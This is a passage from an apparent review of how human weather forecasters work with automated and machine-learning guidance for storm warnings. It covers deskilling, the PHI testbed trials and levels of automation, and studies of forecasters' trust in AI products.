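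Neither graph shows what forecasters could do unaided. A proper test would have the same people work through storms without guidance before they start using a new tool, and again some years later. It would also have to account for anything the tool might teach them, since the people mentioned earlier learned to imitate an algorithm's risk assessments in their own predictions. Until there are such results for warning forecasters, the decay of skill is a plausible risk of unknown size.

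The risk would grow under some plans for the profession. Stuart and colleagues expect that, as automated input improves, forecasters will change routine gridded forecasts only for high-impact events. They also want forecasters to stay expert enough to notice when the automation has gone wrong. Snellman's athlete analogy counts against this combination unless offices also set aside time for practice without guidance.

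### Who answers for the warning

A warning can close schools and empty a town, and someone has to answer for it. *The Role of Expert Warning Forecasters* (Quoetone, Ferree and colleagues, 2003) relays the suggestion that issuing a warning is a social act as well as a scientific decision. The Spinoff reported that the reputation of New Zealand's MetService depended on the outcome when it issued a rare red warning for torrential rain in Canterbury. A forecaster who saw rotation tighten over three radar scans can later give the people affected a much fuller explanation than one who can say only that the model gave 60%.

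No experiment could settle this argument, because it concerns what a weather service owes the public. But it supports a weaker conclusion than its proponents want, because accountability requires the forecaster to have reasons, and a forecaster who starts from the guidance and then checks it against the radar can have them too.

Accountability can also push forecasters towards the guidance. Snellman observed that colleagues usually criticised a forecaster who departed from the guidance and was wrong, but seldom praised one who did so and was right. Agreeing with the guidance is then the safest choice for a forecaster's career. Personal responsibility encourages independent radar analysis only if the office judges forecasters by the reasons they had at the time.

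### When there are too many storms

The most serious practical objection is that careful radar analysis takes time. On 3 May 1999 the Norman office had up to four tornadic supercells at once and sent out a warning or statement every 3.9 minutes on average. To keep up, it divided its area into sectors. Staff issued warnings from as many as four workstations at a time, while others handled spotter reports and oversaw the radio broadcasts. Few offices can do that at short notice, and a smaller team that spends about five minutes on each storm soon falls behind.

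On such a day, the safety net is the only thing monitoring most of the storms, rather than a second opinion on storms a forecaster has examined. How much it helps depends on whether it catches the tornadoes the forecaster misses. In a hypothetical case where a busy forecaster working alone misses 40 of 100 tornadoes, TORP would flag about 23 of those 40 if its 57% detection rate held for them, and none if it failed on the same storms as the forecaster. Distance is one reason to expect some overlap in what they miss. Holiday and colleagues cite research in which forecasters were less likely to warn for tornadoes more than 100 km from the radar, and TORP depends on the same radar beam.

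Some defenders of human expertise already accept that a machine should help to direct it. Ramsdale, a Met Office meteorologist who returned to the relationship between human expertise and AI in *Beyond the forecast* (2026), calls human intervention and intuition vital in *Towards a Future Forecast Process*, a 2024 conference abstract. But the abstract also envisages machine learning that highlights particular hazards so that forecasters can spend their time on those. This proposal draws on coarse weather data and an archive of past warnings, so it is less closely tied to radar than TORP, but a warning desk could divide the work in the same way, with an algorithm ranking the storms and the forecaster still analysing the radar before warning on any of them. The danger is that if nobody has time to open the radar data for low-ranked storms, the forecaster's skill at reading it cannot correct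 the ranking.

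## The case for letting automation write the first draft

Even with an algorithm that ranks storms, the forecaster still has to outline each threat, estimate its motion and keep the warning up to date. Some researchers would give much of this work to software. The software would outline every storm on the radar, follow it from scan to scan and estimate its chance of turning severe. The forecaster would edit any first guesses that look wrong, decide which storms need a warning, and explain the threat to the people who have to act on it.

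### More storms and scans than one person can follow

US forecasters update the location and motion in a storm warning only every 15 to 20 minutes on average, according to *Correcting, Improving, and Verifying Automated Guidance in a New Warning Paradigm* (Harrison, 2018). A storm moving at 40 miles an hour covers 10 to 13 miles in that time. Even at one minute per warning, a forecaster would need six minutes to update six storms, with no time left to look at the radar. The automated system ProbSevere updates every storm it tracks about every two minutes, however many there are.

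Phased-array radars, which scan the sky more often than the present network, would give forecasters even more data to examine. Paul Markowski, head of meteorology at Penn State, told Public Source in 2026 that they could generate terabytes a minute across the country, more than any person could review. In the same article, Jim Kurdzo of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, who helped train a tornado model on thousands of radar images, said that meteorologists are still better than any single model. But he thought such a model could help when forecasters are busy with several dangerous storms and overlook a less obvious tornado.

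A forecaster has to keep up with the dangerous storms rather than with every scan, and those storms are often few, so the number of scans alone doesn't justify having software draft warnings. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) cites a count of the most tornado warnings that a local office had in force at one time, which was four or fewer in about 93% of cases and five or fewer in about 97%. One person can handle roughly that many, since *Findings from the 2014 Hazardous Weather Testbed Probabilistic Hazard Information Experiment* (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2014) reports that forecasters had no trouble with up to four or five hazards, and wanted first guesses from algorithms to help with more complicated events. The argument from volume is therefore strongest for hail and wind, which come from many more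 storms, and for the rare major outbreak.

There is also evidence that software can outline a storm and track it about as well as a forecaster can. Harrison took nearly 1.9 million storm outlines that ProbSevere had produced between April and June 2015, projected them forward along each storm's path, and compared them with the Weather Service's warnings. At the time of the event, the automated areas covered 80% of severe weather reports and the forecasters' warnings covered 78%. But the automated areas were larger on average, which makes it easier to cover a report. The comparison also left out the harder job of choosing which storms to warn for. Harrison scored the automation as though someone had already picked the right storms, when fewer than 1% of the outlines belonged to a storm that produced a report.

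This division of work also suits what people who receive warnings value. In 2017 Karstens and colleagues asked six emergency managers to rate each part of a forecast from 1 to 10. All six gave the forecaster's written discussion a 10, and the storm's time of arrival came second. An arrival time stays accurate only if a forecaster or software keeps correcting the storm's position and motion, and software does this easily. Karstens and colleagues took the discussion's rating as proof that forecasters are irreplaceable. That goes too far now that language models can draft such text, but someone still has to decide what it should tell people.

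### A warning that moves with the storm

The longest trial of this approach used probabilistic hazard information (PHI), an experimental US format in which the warning moves. An ordinary warning polygon stays where the forecaster drew it. Karstens, Smith and colleagues, in *Prototype Tool Development for Creating Probabilistic Hazard Information for Severe Convective Phenomena*, describe how a PHI forecast works:

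1. The forecaster or the software outlines the area that a storm now threatens.
2. The outline gets a speed, a direction, a margin of error for both, and a duration.
3. The forecaster or the software sets a curve showing how the probability of the hazard will change over that time.
4. The tool moves the outline forward in short steps and marks all the ground it will cross. It spreads the probabilities over this swath, with lower values towards the edges.

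A town 30 km ahead of a storm moving at 60 km/h thus gets an arrival time half an hour away and its own probability. Both change when the forecast does. Karstens, Smith and colleagues also suggested that software could issue the information for some low-impact events by itself, so forecasters could concentrate on the dangerous ones.

Researchers tested PHI for three weeks each spring from 2014 to 2017 at the Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, where forecasters use experimental tools on live and replayed weather. Six forecasters took part in each of the first two years and nine in each of the last two, 27 people in all, three of whom took part twice. They came from offices across the country and had their usual radar displays beside the PHI tool. Emergency managers joined in 2015 and broadcasters in 2016, and both groups made simulated decisions from the forecasts as these arrived.

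None of these warnings reached the public, and none of the guidance was a deep-learning rain nowcast. Most of the first guesses came from ProbSevere, which was then a fairly simple statistical model. It combined hail size estimated from radar, cloud-top growth measured by satellite, and the instability and wind shear around the storm.

### Four levels of automation

Karstens and colleagues watched forecasters use the first guesses in 2015, then sorted the ways of working into four levels. The two middle levels differ in who controls the outline.

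| Level | Outline | Motion, probability and text |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual forecast | Forecaster | Forecaster |
| 2. Forecaster geometry | Forecaster | Software supplies at least one, forecaster can change the rest |
| 3. Automated geometry | Software | Software supplies first guesses, forecaster changes at least one |
| 4. Automated forecast | Software | Software |

The level of automation can change as a storm develops. A weak storm might begin at level 4, with software doing everything. As it strengthens, the forecaster opens the forecast, raises the probability and writes a discussion, while the software keeps redrawing the outline (level 3). If the outline drifts away from the hail, the forecaster redraws it and keeps it updated from then on (level 2). For a very dangerous storm, the forecaster may discard the software's first guess altogether (level 1). When the storm weakens, the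 forecaster can hand control back to the software, one element at a time or all at once. Forecasters tended to leave weak storms to the software and to take complete control of the most dangerous ones.

The decision to warn stayed with the forecaster. In 2015 the tool issued only probabilities, and emergency managers said their operating plans depend on whether a warning is in force. Some tried to work out a yes or no from the probabilities. The researchers therefore brought warnings back in 2016, but the software labelled each ProbSevere storm as an advisory, a lower grade of alert, until a forecaster upgraded it. About two-thirds of the products forecasters issued were warnings, though the share ranged from 50% to 95% between individuals.

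### How much forecasters used the first guesses

In 2014 forecasters made their forecasts by hand, which took between 30 seconds and two minutes each. The figures for later years cover forecasts that the software could have drafted:

| Year | How forecasters made their forecasts |
|---|---|
| 2015 | About 60% manual; the rest split between levels 2 and 3 |
| 2016 | Over 80% with automated outlines (level 3); the rest split between levels 1 and 2 |
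| 2017 | Mostly level 3, but with a more even mix |

Karstens and colleagues attribute the year-to-year differences to the tools, noting that ProbSevere itself changed little, so the jump from 2015 to 2016 does not necessarily show growing trust. In 2015 a forecaster who adjusted an outline took control of it, sometimes without realising. In 2016 a checkbox let forecasters hand the outline to the software or take it back. But the buttons for reshaping the outline still appeared when the software was in control, so some forecasters carefully adjusted an outline, issued the forecast and found that the tool had not saved their changes. These forecasts were logged as level 3, so the 80% figure includes some forecasters who had tried to override the outline and failed. The researchers removed the misleading buttons in 2017, and forecasters drew more of their own outlines.

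The mix of forecasts behind the percentages probably changed too. In 2015, software offered first guesses for tornadoes, but forecasters seldom used them. In 2016, it did not draft tornado forecasts, so those would have dropped out of the count, raising the share of automated outlines even if forecasters' habits stayed the same.

More automation didn't always save time. Forecasts took about a minute longer in 2016 than in the other years, even though that year had the highest share of automated outlines. Karstens and colleagues suspect that forecasters were slowed by confusing outline controls, a separate label for confidence, and having to choose a probability threshold for each polygon. Level 3 forecasts became quicker in 2017, after the researchers had addressed all three problems. Forecasters also spent time writing longer discussions once they had emergency managers as an audience. Some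 of the time that automation saved may have gone into those discussions, but the logs can't show how much.

### What they changed

When forecasters worked at levels 2 and 3, they replaced some parts of the first guess far more often than others:

| Element | Share of forecasts in which forecasters overrode it |
|---|---|
| Discussion text | Over 80% |
| Probability trend | Over 80% |
| Speed | 40–50% |
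| Direction | 40–50% |
| Outline | 10–20% |

These rates don't simply measure distrust. Forecasters replaced the text because they had something to tell emergency managers, which was the purpose of the design. The low rate for outlines is partly a matter of definition, since overriding an outline moves a forecaster from level 3 to level 2. It mostly reflects how popular level 3 was, and it leaves out forecasters who thought an outline so poor that they started again at level 1. The rates for speed and direction are more informative. Forecasters disagreed with the software's estimate of a storm's motion almost half the time, even when they accepted its outline.

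Until 2017, the first guess for the probability trend started at ProbSevere's current probability and fell in a straight line to zero by the end of the forecast, even when the storm was about to strengthen. In 2016, forecasters kept the first-guess probability only about 5% of the time.

For 2017, Harrison trained a group of machine-learning models on each storm's recent history and surroundings to predict how ProbSevere's probability would change. The average of their predictions became the new first guess, and acceptance of the first-guess probability rose to about 30%. That figure covers only the starting value, so a forecaster could accept the starting value and still redraw the rest of the curve. Most changes were small, with a median difference of about three percentage points between the forecaster's probability and the model's. Counting overrides does not distinguish these small changes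 from complete rejections.

Harrison concluded that forecasters generally trusted or agreed with the new trends. Agreement is the safer interpretation, because he analysed only replayed cases with very severe storms. Almost every storm that forecasters warned for had a ProbSevere probability above 90%, and anyone looking at such a storm would have chosen a high number. Most of the forecasters had not taken part in 2016, so the rise does not show that individuals changed their minds.

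### When the tracking broke

Forecasters had good reason to take control in 2015, because their warnings could disappear. ProbSevere identified each storm by finding a peak in the radar echoes and growing an outline around it. It numbered the outline and used the position of its centre to find the same storm on the next scan. If the storm merged with another or split in two, the centre could jump so far that the software treated the storm as new and gave it a new number. The forecaster's warning was attached to the old number, so it vanished from the emergency managers' screens even though the storm was still there.

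Changes in the weather caused some of these breaks, but others happened when the storm had hardly changed. The forecaster had to notice and repair each one. Many forecasters avoided the problem by taking over the outline, which brought back the work that automation was supposed to save. By the definitions used earlier, many of these takeovers were correct overrides, because the forecaster had seen the software fail and acted to keep a warning in force.

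In 2016 the researchers changed the tool so that, after a break, it put the lost outline back on the map and hid any new automated outline underneath. The forecaster could then transfer the old warning's details to the new outline or let the old warning expire. This worked well when there were few storms, but when neighbouring storms kept merging and splitting, the repairs became a substantial task in themselves.

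Harrison addressed the cause with a program that fits a line through a storm's past positions and extends it to the present. If a supposedly new storm lies within 10 km of the predicted position, the program gives it the earlier storm's number. The program also handles splits and mergers. Forecasters used it in 2017, and Karstens and colleagues report far fewer needless breaks, although they call the evidence anecdotal.

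The tracking problem weakens the argument from volume. Forecasters in 2014 had most wanted first guesses for events with several kinds of storm and complicated development, but the software was least dependable in those events because storms merge and split most often in them.

### Why tornadoes stayed manual

The 2015 tool also drafted tornado forecasts from radar measurements of rotation, but it drew far too many outlines, and forecasters ended up deleting them and starting again. They recommended making tornado forecasts by hand, and the researchers followed that advice for the remaining two years. This choice had a drawback but was reasonable, because an office seldom has more than four or five tornado warnings in force at once.

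James, Ling and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasters' Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis*, timed nine replayed sessions from 2016. Forecasters handled an average of 4.3 tornado outlines per session and spent about five minutes on each forecast or update. They spent under three minutes on those for severe thunderstorms, where software could supply the outline. Part of the difference is that a tornado outline has to fit a much smaller area. If all the tornado outlines were active at once, a single round of updates would take more than 20 minutes, which is longer than many tornadoes last. Tornado forecasts also produced the highest workload scores.

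Forecasters working by hand still used guidance. In *Tornado Warning Decision Making with the Probabilistic Hazard Information Tool*, Gillespie, LaDue and Karstens studied what forecasters said aloud during two of the replayed cases from 2017. In a case from Topeka, Kansas, forecasters mentioned radar and the Warn-on-Forecast ensemble most. One forecaster issued an advisory 19 minutes before a brief tornado. The storm already had rotation aloft and the ensemble predicted that it would continue, so the forecaster drew a curve that peaked 30–45 minutes ahead. The straight-line first guess for severe storms could not have shown that peak.

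The same case shows a difficulty with frequent updates. Another forecaster raised the probability of a tornado several times, but the next radar scan would show a weaker storm. By the time the forecaster issued a lower figure, the storm looked organised again. The forecaster eventually kept the probability between 40% and 60% because the surrounding air favoured tornadoes. Software that responds to every scan would need a similar way to keep its probabilities steady, or emergency managers would receive a reversal every two minutes.

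### Automated and human probabilities

The 2014 tests included a direct comparison on two severe hail events. *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Forecasting Methodology for Severe Convective Weather*, the 2015 paper on those tests, found that the forecasters' PHI forecasts had more skill than conventional warnings. In their later summary of the paper, Karstens and colleagues add that automated probabilities could be more reliable than the forecasters' own, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The automated forecasts also had a smaller false alarm area, but they did worse on the traditional warning scores.

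The test probably favoured the software on reliability. It used a radar estimate of hail size to determine whether hail had occurred, and the automated guidance used the same kind of estimate. A forecaster who correctly doubted the radar would have scored worse for it. The test also covered only two hail events, so it can't show how the comparison would turn out for tornadoes or wind.

Harrison's 2017 results have a similar weakness. The new automated trends were more reliable than the forecasters' versions, but he compared both with the probability ProbSevere later gave rather than with severe weather on the ground. The models had learned to predict that probability, whereas forecasters were marking their confidence that the storm would still be severe, which they lowered sharply beyond 45 minutes.

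### Whether the overrides were right

Nobody in these tests checked each override against what the storm later did. *Verification and Analysis of Probabilistic Hazards Information Guidance* (Harrison, Karstens and McGovern, 2017) reports, from a preliminary analysis of the first three years, that forecasters had trouble understanding the basis for the automated guidance and that their frequent changes were sometimes harmful. It does not report how many were.

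The closest thing to a test is Harrison's analysis of the replayed cases from 2017, in which he recalculated forecasts based on automated storm outlines without the forecasters' changes. About 75% of the forecasts as issued contained a report of severe weather at the time it happened, compared with 70% for the automation alone. Forecasters could widen an outline by adding a margin around it, and when Harrison removed only these margins, the figure fell to 69%. The whole gain at the time of the report therefore came from enlarging the area, which also puts more people under a warning unnecessarily. At 20–30 minutes ahead, the automation alone did slightly better, and beyond about 35 minutes the forecasters did. The cases contained only 41 reports, too few to put much weight on differences of this size.

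The wider results have similar limits. Each forecaster used an unfamiliar tool for a week, the tool changed every year and sometimes between weeks, and different people worked on different storms. These conditions suited the researchers' aim of finding and fixing problems, but they make the yearly percentages a poor guide to what forecasters would do after a year with a finished version.

### Where PHI stands

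PHI has not replaced the warning polygon in the United States. Gillespie and colleagues still called it experimental in 2021, four years after the last of these tests. The guidance behind PHI has advanced further, and the third version of ProbSevere is now in operational use. Forecasters consult it when making warning decisions, but under the Weather Service's routine they still draw the polygon and update the warning themselves.

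## The case for trust earned through experience

Another group of researchers thinks that forecasters learn how far to trust guidance by using it, and that this trust varies with the forecaster, the office and the storm. They doubt that anyone can decide how forecasters and software should divide the work before forecasters have used the tool. Under both radar-led warning and automated first drafts, that division is set in advance. Most of these researchers belong to or work with AI2ES, an institute funded by the US National Science Foundation to study trustworthy AI for weather, climate and coastal oceans.

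### Trustworthiness as a judgement

Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2025), in *(Re)Conceptualizing trustworthy AI*, argue that developers cannot build all of a model's trustworthiness into it. They call trustworthiness perceptual, because users decide for themselves whether, when and how far to trust a model's output, even if its developers followed every standard. Trustworthiness also depends on context, such as how much time the user has and how much is at stake. Amy McGovern, who directs AI2ES, puts it more briefly in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*: "trust is relational and trustworthiness is perceptual". Governments, by contrast, often describe trustworthy AI as a list of properties, such as accuracy, transparency and lack of bias, that a developer can build in and an assessor can check.

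Trust is relational in the sense that it holds between a particular person and a particular tool. Two forecasters in different regions can therefore reasonably trust TORP, the tornado algorithm, differently. Trust in a tool can also differ from confidence in one of its forecasts. Bostrom, Demuth and colleagues, in *Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, describe a forecaster who considers some guidance skilful in one weather situation but has little confidence in its predictions in another.

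Other people affect trust too. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, a wildfire analyst relies on a fire-weather model partly because an experienced meteorologist is there to interpret it. The question now extends to language models. The programme that NOAA (2026) published for its AI workshop in August lists a talk on relational trust by Daniel Nietfeld of CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, under the title *Who issued this warning?*

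Researchers disagree about whether trust can be judged right or wrong by an outside standard. In their 2004 review, Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the automation is. Others think trust is too subjective and emotional to be judged by performance standards alone. Bostrom and colleagues, who include Lee, call for close scrutiny of efforts to calibrate trust. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO, describes work on a common, transparent standard for comparing AI forecasts with physics-based ones.

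Even if trust is a personal judgement, it might still be possible to set in advance how much weight forecasters should give a tool. Forecasters who form their own judgements may do worse than a simple rule, such as warning whenever TORP reaches 30%. A better argument against a fixed weight is that a tool's accuracy changes with the region and the distance from the radar. But developers can measure and publish many of those differences, so experience matters most for the ones they have not measured.

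### Sixteen forecasters and two new tools

The main evidence for this view comes from interviews with 16 National Weather Service forecasters, each from a different office. Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) conducted the interviews between October 2021 and May 2022 and reported them in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*. The forecasters had one to 29 years' experience in the service, with a median of 16. Five were science and operations officers, who bring new research and training into an office. A typical interview lasted an hour and a half.

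Each forecaster assessed one of two experimental products. Nine saw a convolutional neural network's probabilities that a storm would be a supercell, part of a line, or disorganised. The other seven saw a random forest's probability of hail at least an inch across. Both products forecast up to 36 hours ahead, so they would help an office prepare for a day of storms rather than decide whether to issue a warning for a particular storm. The forecasters had never seen the products before and did not use them to make a forecast.

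Cains and colleagues first asked how forecasters choose guidance in general. Most wanted to understand the guidance they used, but they differed in what they meant by that. One said "I don't trust black boxes", while another was happy to adopt a model that performed well without knowing what went into it. Several wanted to know where a model is strong and where it is weak, and one described building up a mental "catalog or library" of which model suits which situation. They learned this by using a model repeatedly, and a colleague's recommendation or a study done elsewhere was not enough. They had limited time for this. One forecaster's office sometimes checked after an event whether a new tool would have helped.

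In a survey before the interview, at least half the forecasters rated seven things as essential both for learning new guidance and for using it in operations. They wanted to know how it verifies, how that compares with other guidance, when it fails and what its inputs are. They also wanted to compare it with observations, interact with it, and see the inputs behind a particular value.

After a short introduction, the forecasters rated their product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. They then read six pieces of information about it, thinking aloud, and sorted each by its effect on their trust. Afterward they rated the product again.

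| Information | Saw it | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model technique | 16 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training | 16 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Verification | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Developers | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm type) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input variables (hail) | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Results with a different weather model (storm type) | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Comparison with the national hail outlook (hail) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

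The published counts for training cover only 14 of the 16 forecasters.

Forecasters often reacted differently to the same information. Some were reassured that people had sorted the storm-type network's training images by hand, while others pointed out that experts disagree about storm types. Familiar data sources raised trust in the training, but one forecaster wanted more cases from a longer period to cover seasonal differences. Verification statistics helped nearly everyone, though a few forecasters did not have enough information to interpret them.

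Forecasters who valued knowing the developers mentioned respected institutions and having operational forecasters on the team. The hail model used input variables that forecasters would use themselves, but some still wanted to know how sensitive it was to each one. All nine who tried the interactive display liked it, partly because they could check whether storms developed as they expected. Forecasters were most divided over the item about the storm-type network, which was trained on one weather model's output and then applied to another's. Two saw this as a reason for caution.

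The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three people in the hail group declined to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, with most at 7 or above. One forecaster whose final rating was 8 still wanted personal experience with the product before trusting it more. Cains and colleagues concluded that forecasters judge guidance in three overlapping phases: an introduction, further study outside their forecasting duties, and experience in real operations.

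In the interviews, researchers directly observed only the introduction. The study's account of the later phases relies on forecasters' descriptions of how they usually work. It is also hard to tell how much of the rise in ratings came from the information itself. Every forecaster who rated a product twice read about it in between, so some of the increase may have come from spending more time with the product in front of researchers who were plainly interested in it.

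### What forecasters hope for and fear

Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, combined these 16 interviews with 13 they held between December 2022 and July 2023 about experimental guidance for coastal fog. They picked offices at random from areas where the hazard occurs, although an office could decline. They asked all 29 forecasters what they associated with artificial intelligence and machine learning, and how they felt about the use of these technologies in forecasting. With 12 of the forecasters, the interviewers called the product "new guidance" and did not mention AI until the end of the interview.

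None of those 12 thought less of the product when they learned what it was, and some liked it more. One forecaster would probably assume that a product using machine learning was better than one that didn't use it, but admitted this "probably wouldn't be the right way to think about it". Nobody opposed the use of machine learning, but Wirz and colleagues caution that opponents may have declined to take part or kept quiet in front of the researchers. Forecasters in the later interviews had more hands-on experience and expressed more reservations.

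Most of the forecasters hoped for guidance that performs better. They also mentioned faster and more frequent runs, finer detail, correction of known biases, and the ability to find patterns in more data than a person can examine. Many expected to spend more time explaining the weather to emergency managers and other partners.

The forecasters worried about losing their jobs, models too opaque to use with confidence, and forecasts that jump from run to run. Several thought machine learning would miss extreme events because its training data contained so few. One forecaster, who had used machine learning for a master's degree, feared that "it's really easy for those tools to become trusted" and then used in conditions they were never trained for. This is a problem for trust based on experience, because a year of good results on ordinary storms is weak evidence of how a tool will handle an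 extreme one.

Some of the optimism came from misunderstandings. Several forecasters believed that these models keep learning from their mistakes, but developers usually train a model once and retrain it only occasionally. A forecaster who believes this may stop worrying about a fault that is still there. Another forecaster praised machine learning for being free of human bias, although people had labelled the storms used to train one of the products.

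### Stated trust and actual use

A forecaster can rate a product 8 out of 10 and never open it during a storm. Cains and colleagues acknowledge that intentions and behaviour may differ, and suggest comparing their results with what forecasters do in training sessions or live operations. They found no obvious conflict between the survey answers and the think-aloud task, but both record what people say rather than what they do. So does a 2021 testbed survey of 133 forecasters, researchers and students that McGovern describes.

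Even within the interviews, forecasters' stated needs did not reliably predict what affected their ratings. Fewer than half considered information about the model's technique and developers essential, yet it raised trust for most of them. These answers are consistent, since information can be helpful without being essential, but they suggest that developers should not rely on stated needs to predict how people will respond.

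The group's terms can also hide the problem. McGovern quotes a definition from the group's earlier work that treats trust partly as how much someone relies on a thing. If trust includes reliance, nobody can test whether one predicts the other.

Bostrom and colleagues call for long-term studies of professionals using particular AI models. They warn that laboratory experiments and testbeds can miss much of what shapes trust in operations, where forecasters have many other sources and little time. At the warning desk, researchers would record the same forecasters' trust and decisions over several storm seasons.

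Germany's weather service, DWD, has tried a version of this approach with a machine-learning model for global forecasts, which look much further ahead than nowcasts. *AICON* (2026) describes how DWD's forecasters compared the new model with others almost daily before it went into operation, so that they had time to learn its properties and build trust, and could give the developers feedback. They judged its quality very similar to that of DWD's physics-based model, but noticed that, like other models, it underestimated the heaviest rain in a few more extreme situations. The evaluation used no objective measures, so it can't show whether the forecasters trusted the model the right amount.

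### Learning from rare storms

Forecasters see few tornadoes, so they have little experience from which to judge a tool like TORP. Suppose that 100 forecasters each see five tornadoes, and that TORP has a 57% chance of flagging each one, as in its published tests. About six forecasters will see it flag all five, and about 11 will see it flag one or none. These two groups would form opposite opinions of the same tool, both based on real experience.

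Seeing more storms helps a forecaster judge a tool, but slowly. To tell a tool that detects 70% of tornadoes from one that detects 57%, a forecaster would need to see about 85 tornadoes. The forecaster would then have an 80% chance of recognising the better tool and a 5% chance of mistaking the worse one for it. At two tornadoes a year, seeing that many would take more than 40 years.

False alarms are much easier to learn about than misses, because where TORP's flags are usually wrong, it flags far more storms than there are tornadoes to miss. In the Western Region, where 85% of flags are wrong, a forecaster who checks ten has about an 82% chance of finding at least eight wrong. At the national rate of about half, the chance would be only about 5%. A western forecaster could learn quite quickly to discount the flags, if people see and report the tornadoes that do occur. Personal experience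 is a reasonable way to learn about a tool's common errors, but not its rare ones.

A few bad cases can also have a lasting effect. *From Binary to Bilingual* (2025), on the Weather Service's AI translation programme, notes that repeated good experiences can strengthen trust, while bad ones can erode it quickly. A forecaster who stops opening TORP after it misses two early tornadoes will not see it catch the next three, whereas one whose first cases go well will keep using it and eventually see it fail. Forecasters are therefore less likely to correct a first impression that is too low than one that is too high, which would push them as a group towards dismissing the tool. Those who start with good cases may still overtrust it until they see it fail, possibly during a dangerous storm.

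Developers can mislead people with single cases too. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), from the European weather centre, argues that trust needs more than strong overall scores and presents selected cases. In one, AIFS predicted the record-breaking US Gulf Coast snow of January 2025 ten days ahead, earlier than ECMWF's conventional model did. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* describes a much larger test, on about 160,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records from 2020. Many of those records presumably came from the same heatwaves and storms, but they are still better evidence about extremes than one snowfall. Neither example involves nowcasts.

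Studying past cases can give forecasters experience beyond their own shifts. Most forecasters surveyed by Cains and colleagues considered it essential to examine a tool's predictions for past cases while learning to use it, and one trusted guidance because of small case studies they had done. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), which McGovern helped develop, is a shared collection of high-impact events, with data and scoring methods, designed for testing global models. A similar archive for nowcasts could show every forecaster hundreds of tornadoes during training. It would also need many storms that produced no tornado, so that forecasters could see the tool's false alarms.

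### When trust and accuracy differ

Research on global AI models shows that people's ratings can differ from measured accuracy. In spring 2024, participants at the Hazardous Weather Testbed compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet v2, with GFS, the US government's physics-based global model. The comparison covered forecasts of wind, pressure patterns and temperature seven days ahead, with rainfall from GraphCast only. *Advancing Hazardous Weather Prediction in the 2024 NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed*, by Clark, Jirak and colleagues, reports that more than 160 forecasters and researchers took part in the experiment as a whole.

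GFS received the highest average rating and was the favourite on 11 of 20 days. GraphCast's average was statistically similar, and the other two were rated lower. But participants picked GFS as the best more often than it had the best objective score. McGovern suggests that they liked its more realistic detail, which can make a forecast look more convincing even when the weather is in the wrong place. They may also have found it familiar, since the map they used as the truth came from the GFS analysis.

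Agreement with a forecaster's own expectations can have a similar effect. In the interviews by Cains and colleagues, forecasters who gave high initial ratings often said that the output matched their conceptual model of the storms. Such a match is some evidence of quality, because experienced forecasters are often right. But guidance is most useful when it corrects a forecaster's mistake, and in those cases it will not match what the forecaster expects. One forecaster who gave an 8 added that a mismatch would not have meant the guidance was wrong. Cains and colleagues suggest studying what forecasters do when an explanation of how a model works contradicts their physical understanding.

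The relational account is consistent with these results. Wirz and colleagues (2025) describe how people judge trustworthiness, and their description can be accurate even if those judgments are wrong. A weather service that accepts the account would still need verification to find out whose trust is misplaced.

Tools also change faster than forecasters can get to know them. According to NOAA (2025), participants in the 2025 experiment evaluated five AI models at the same seven-day range. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that NOAA had put a new set of AI-driven global models into operation by December 2025. On the warning desk, ProbSevere's third version replaced models that some forecasters had used for years. What they had learned about the old models' weaknesses may no longer have applied.

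Bostrom and colleagues see delivering a model as only the start of maintaining users' trust in it. McGovern presents a development process in which forecasters help set the goals and evaluate each version, and developers return to the design when problems appear. Ideally, one or two forecasters would sponsor a project and give regular feedback. Forecasters' involvement could remove faults that an outsider would miss, but it could also raise trust for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. One forecaster told Cains and colleagues that a product seems more trustworthy when people from other local offices have contributed to it. To check whether that trust is deserved, developers could run each new version on past storms from the forecaster's own area and show where its output had changed.

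## Whether guidance and forecasters' edits improve the forecast

Forecasters can trust a tool and use it every day without issuing better forecasts. To find out whether guidance helps, researchers have to compare the scores of forecasters who have it with the scores of those who don't. To find out whether forecasters' edits help, they have to compare the forecasts issued with the guidance alone. Guidance can help forecasters even when their edits make it worse. For example, if a forecaster scores 0.30 alone, the guidance scores 0.50 alone, and the forecaster using the guidance scores 0.45, the guidance has raised the forecaster's score by 0.15, but the edits have lowered the guidance's score by 0.05.

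### Forecasting with and without machine learning

The best evidence on the first comparison comes from a trial at the Hazardous Weather Testbed in May and early June 2022, which Flora, Gallo and colleagues report in *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (2024). Two groups had the full output of WoFS, the ensemble of physics-based storm forecasts. One group also had WoFS-ML-Severe, which uses fairly simple machine-learning models to estimate from the WoFS output each storm's probability of a tornado, of hail at least an inch across, and of gusts of at least 50 knots. These storm-by-storm probabilities are a different kind of guidance from deep-learning rain nowcasts.

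The organisers assigned people to the groups at random, so nobody could choose the one with machine learning. Each group had two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six other people, such as researchers and model developers. Most attended for one week and spent some days in each group. Everyone took part online because of Covid restrictions, and the groups used separate video calls. They forecast live weather, and the forecast area changed from day to day.

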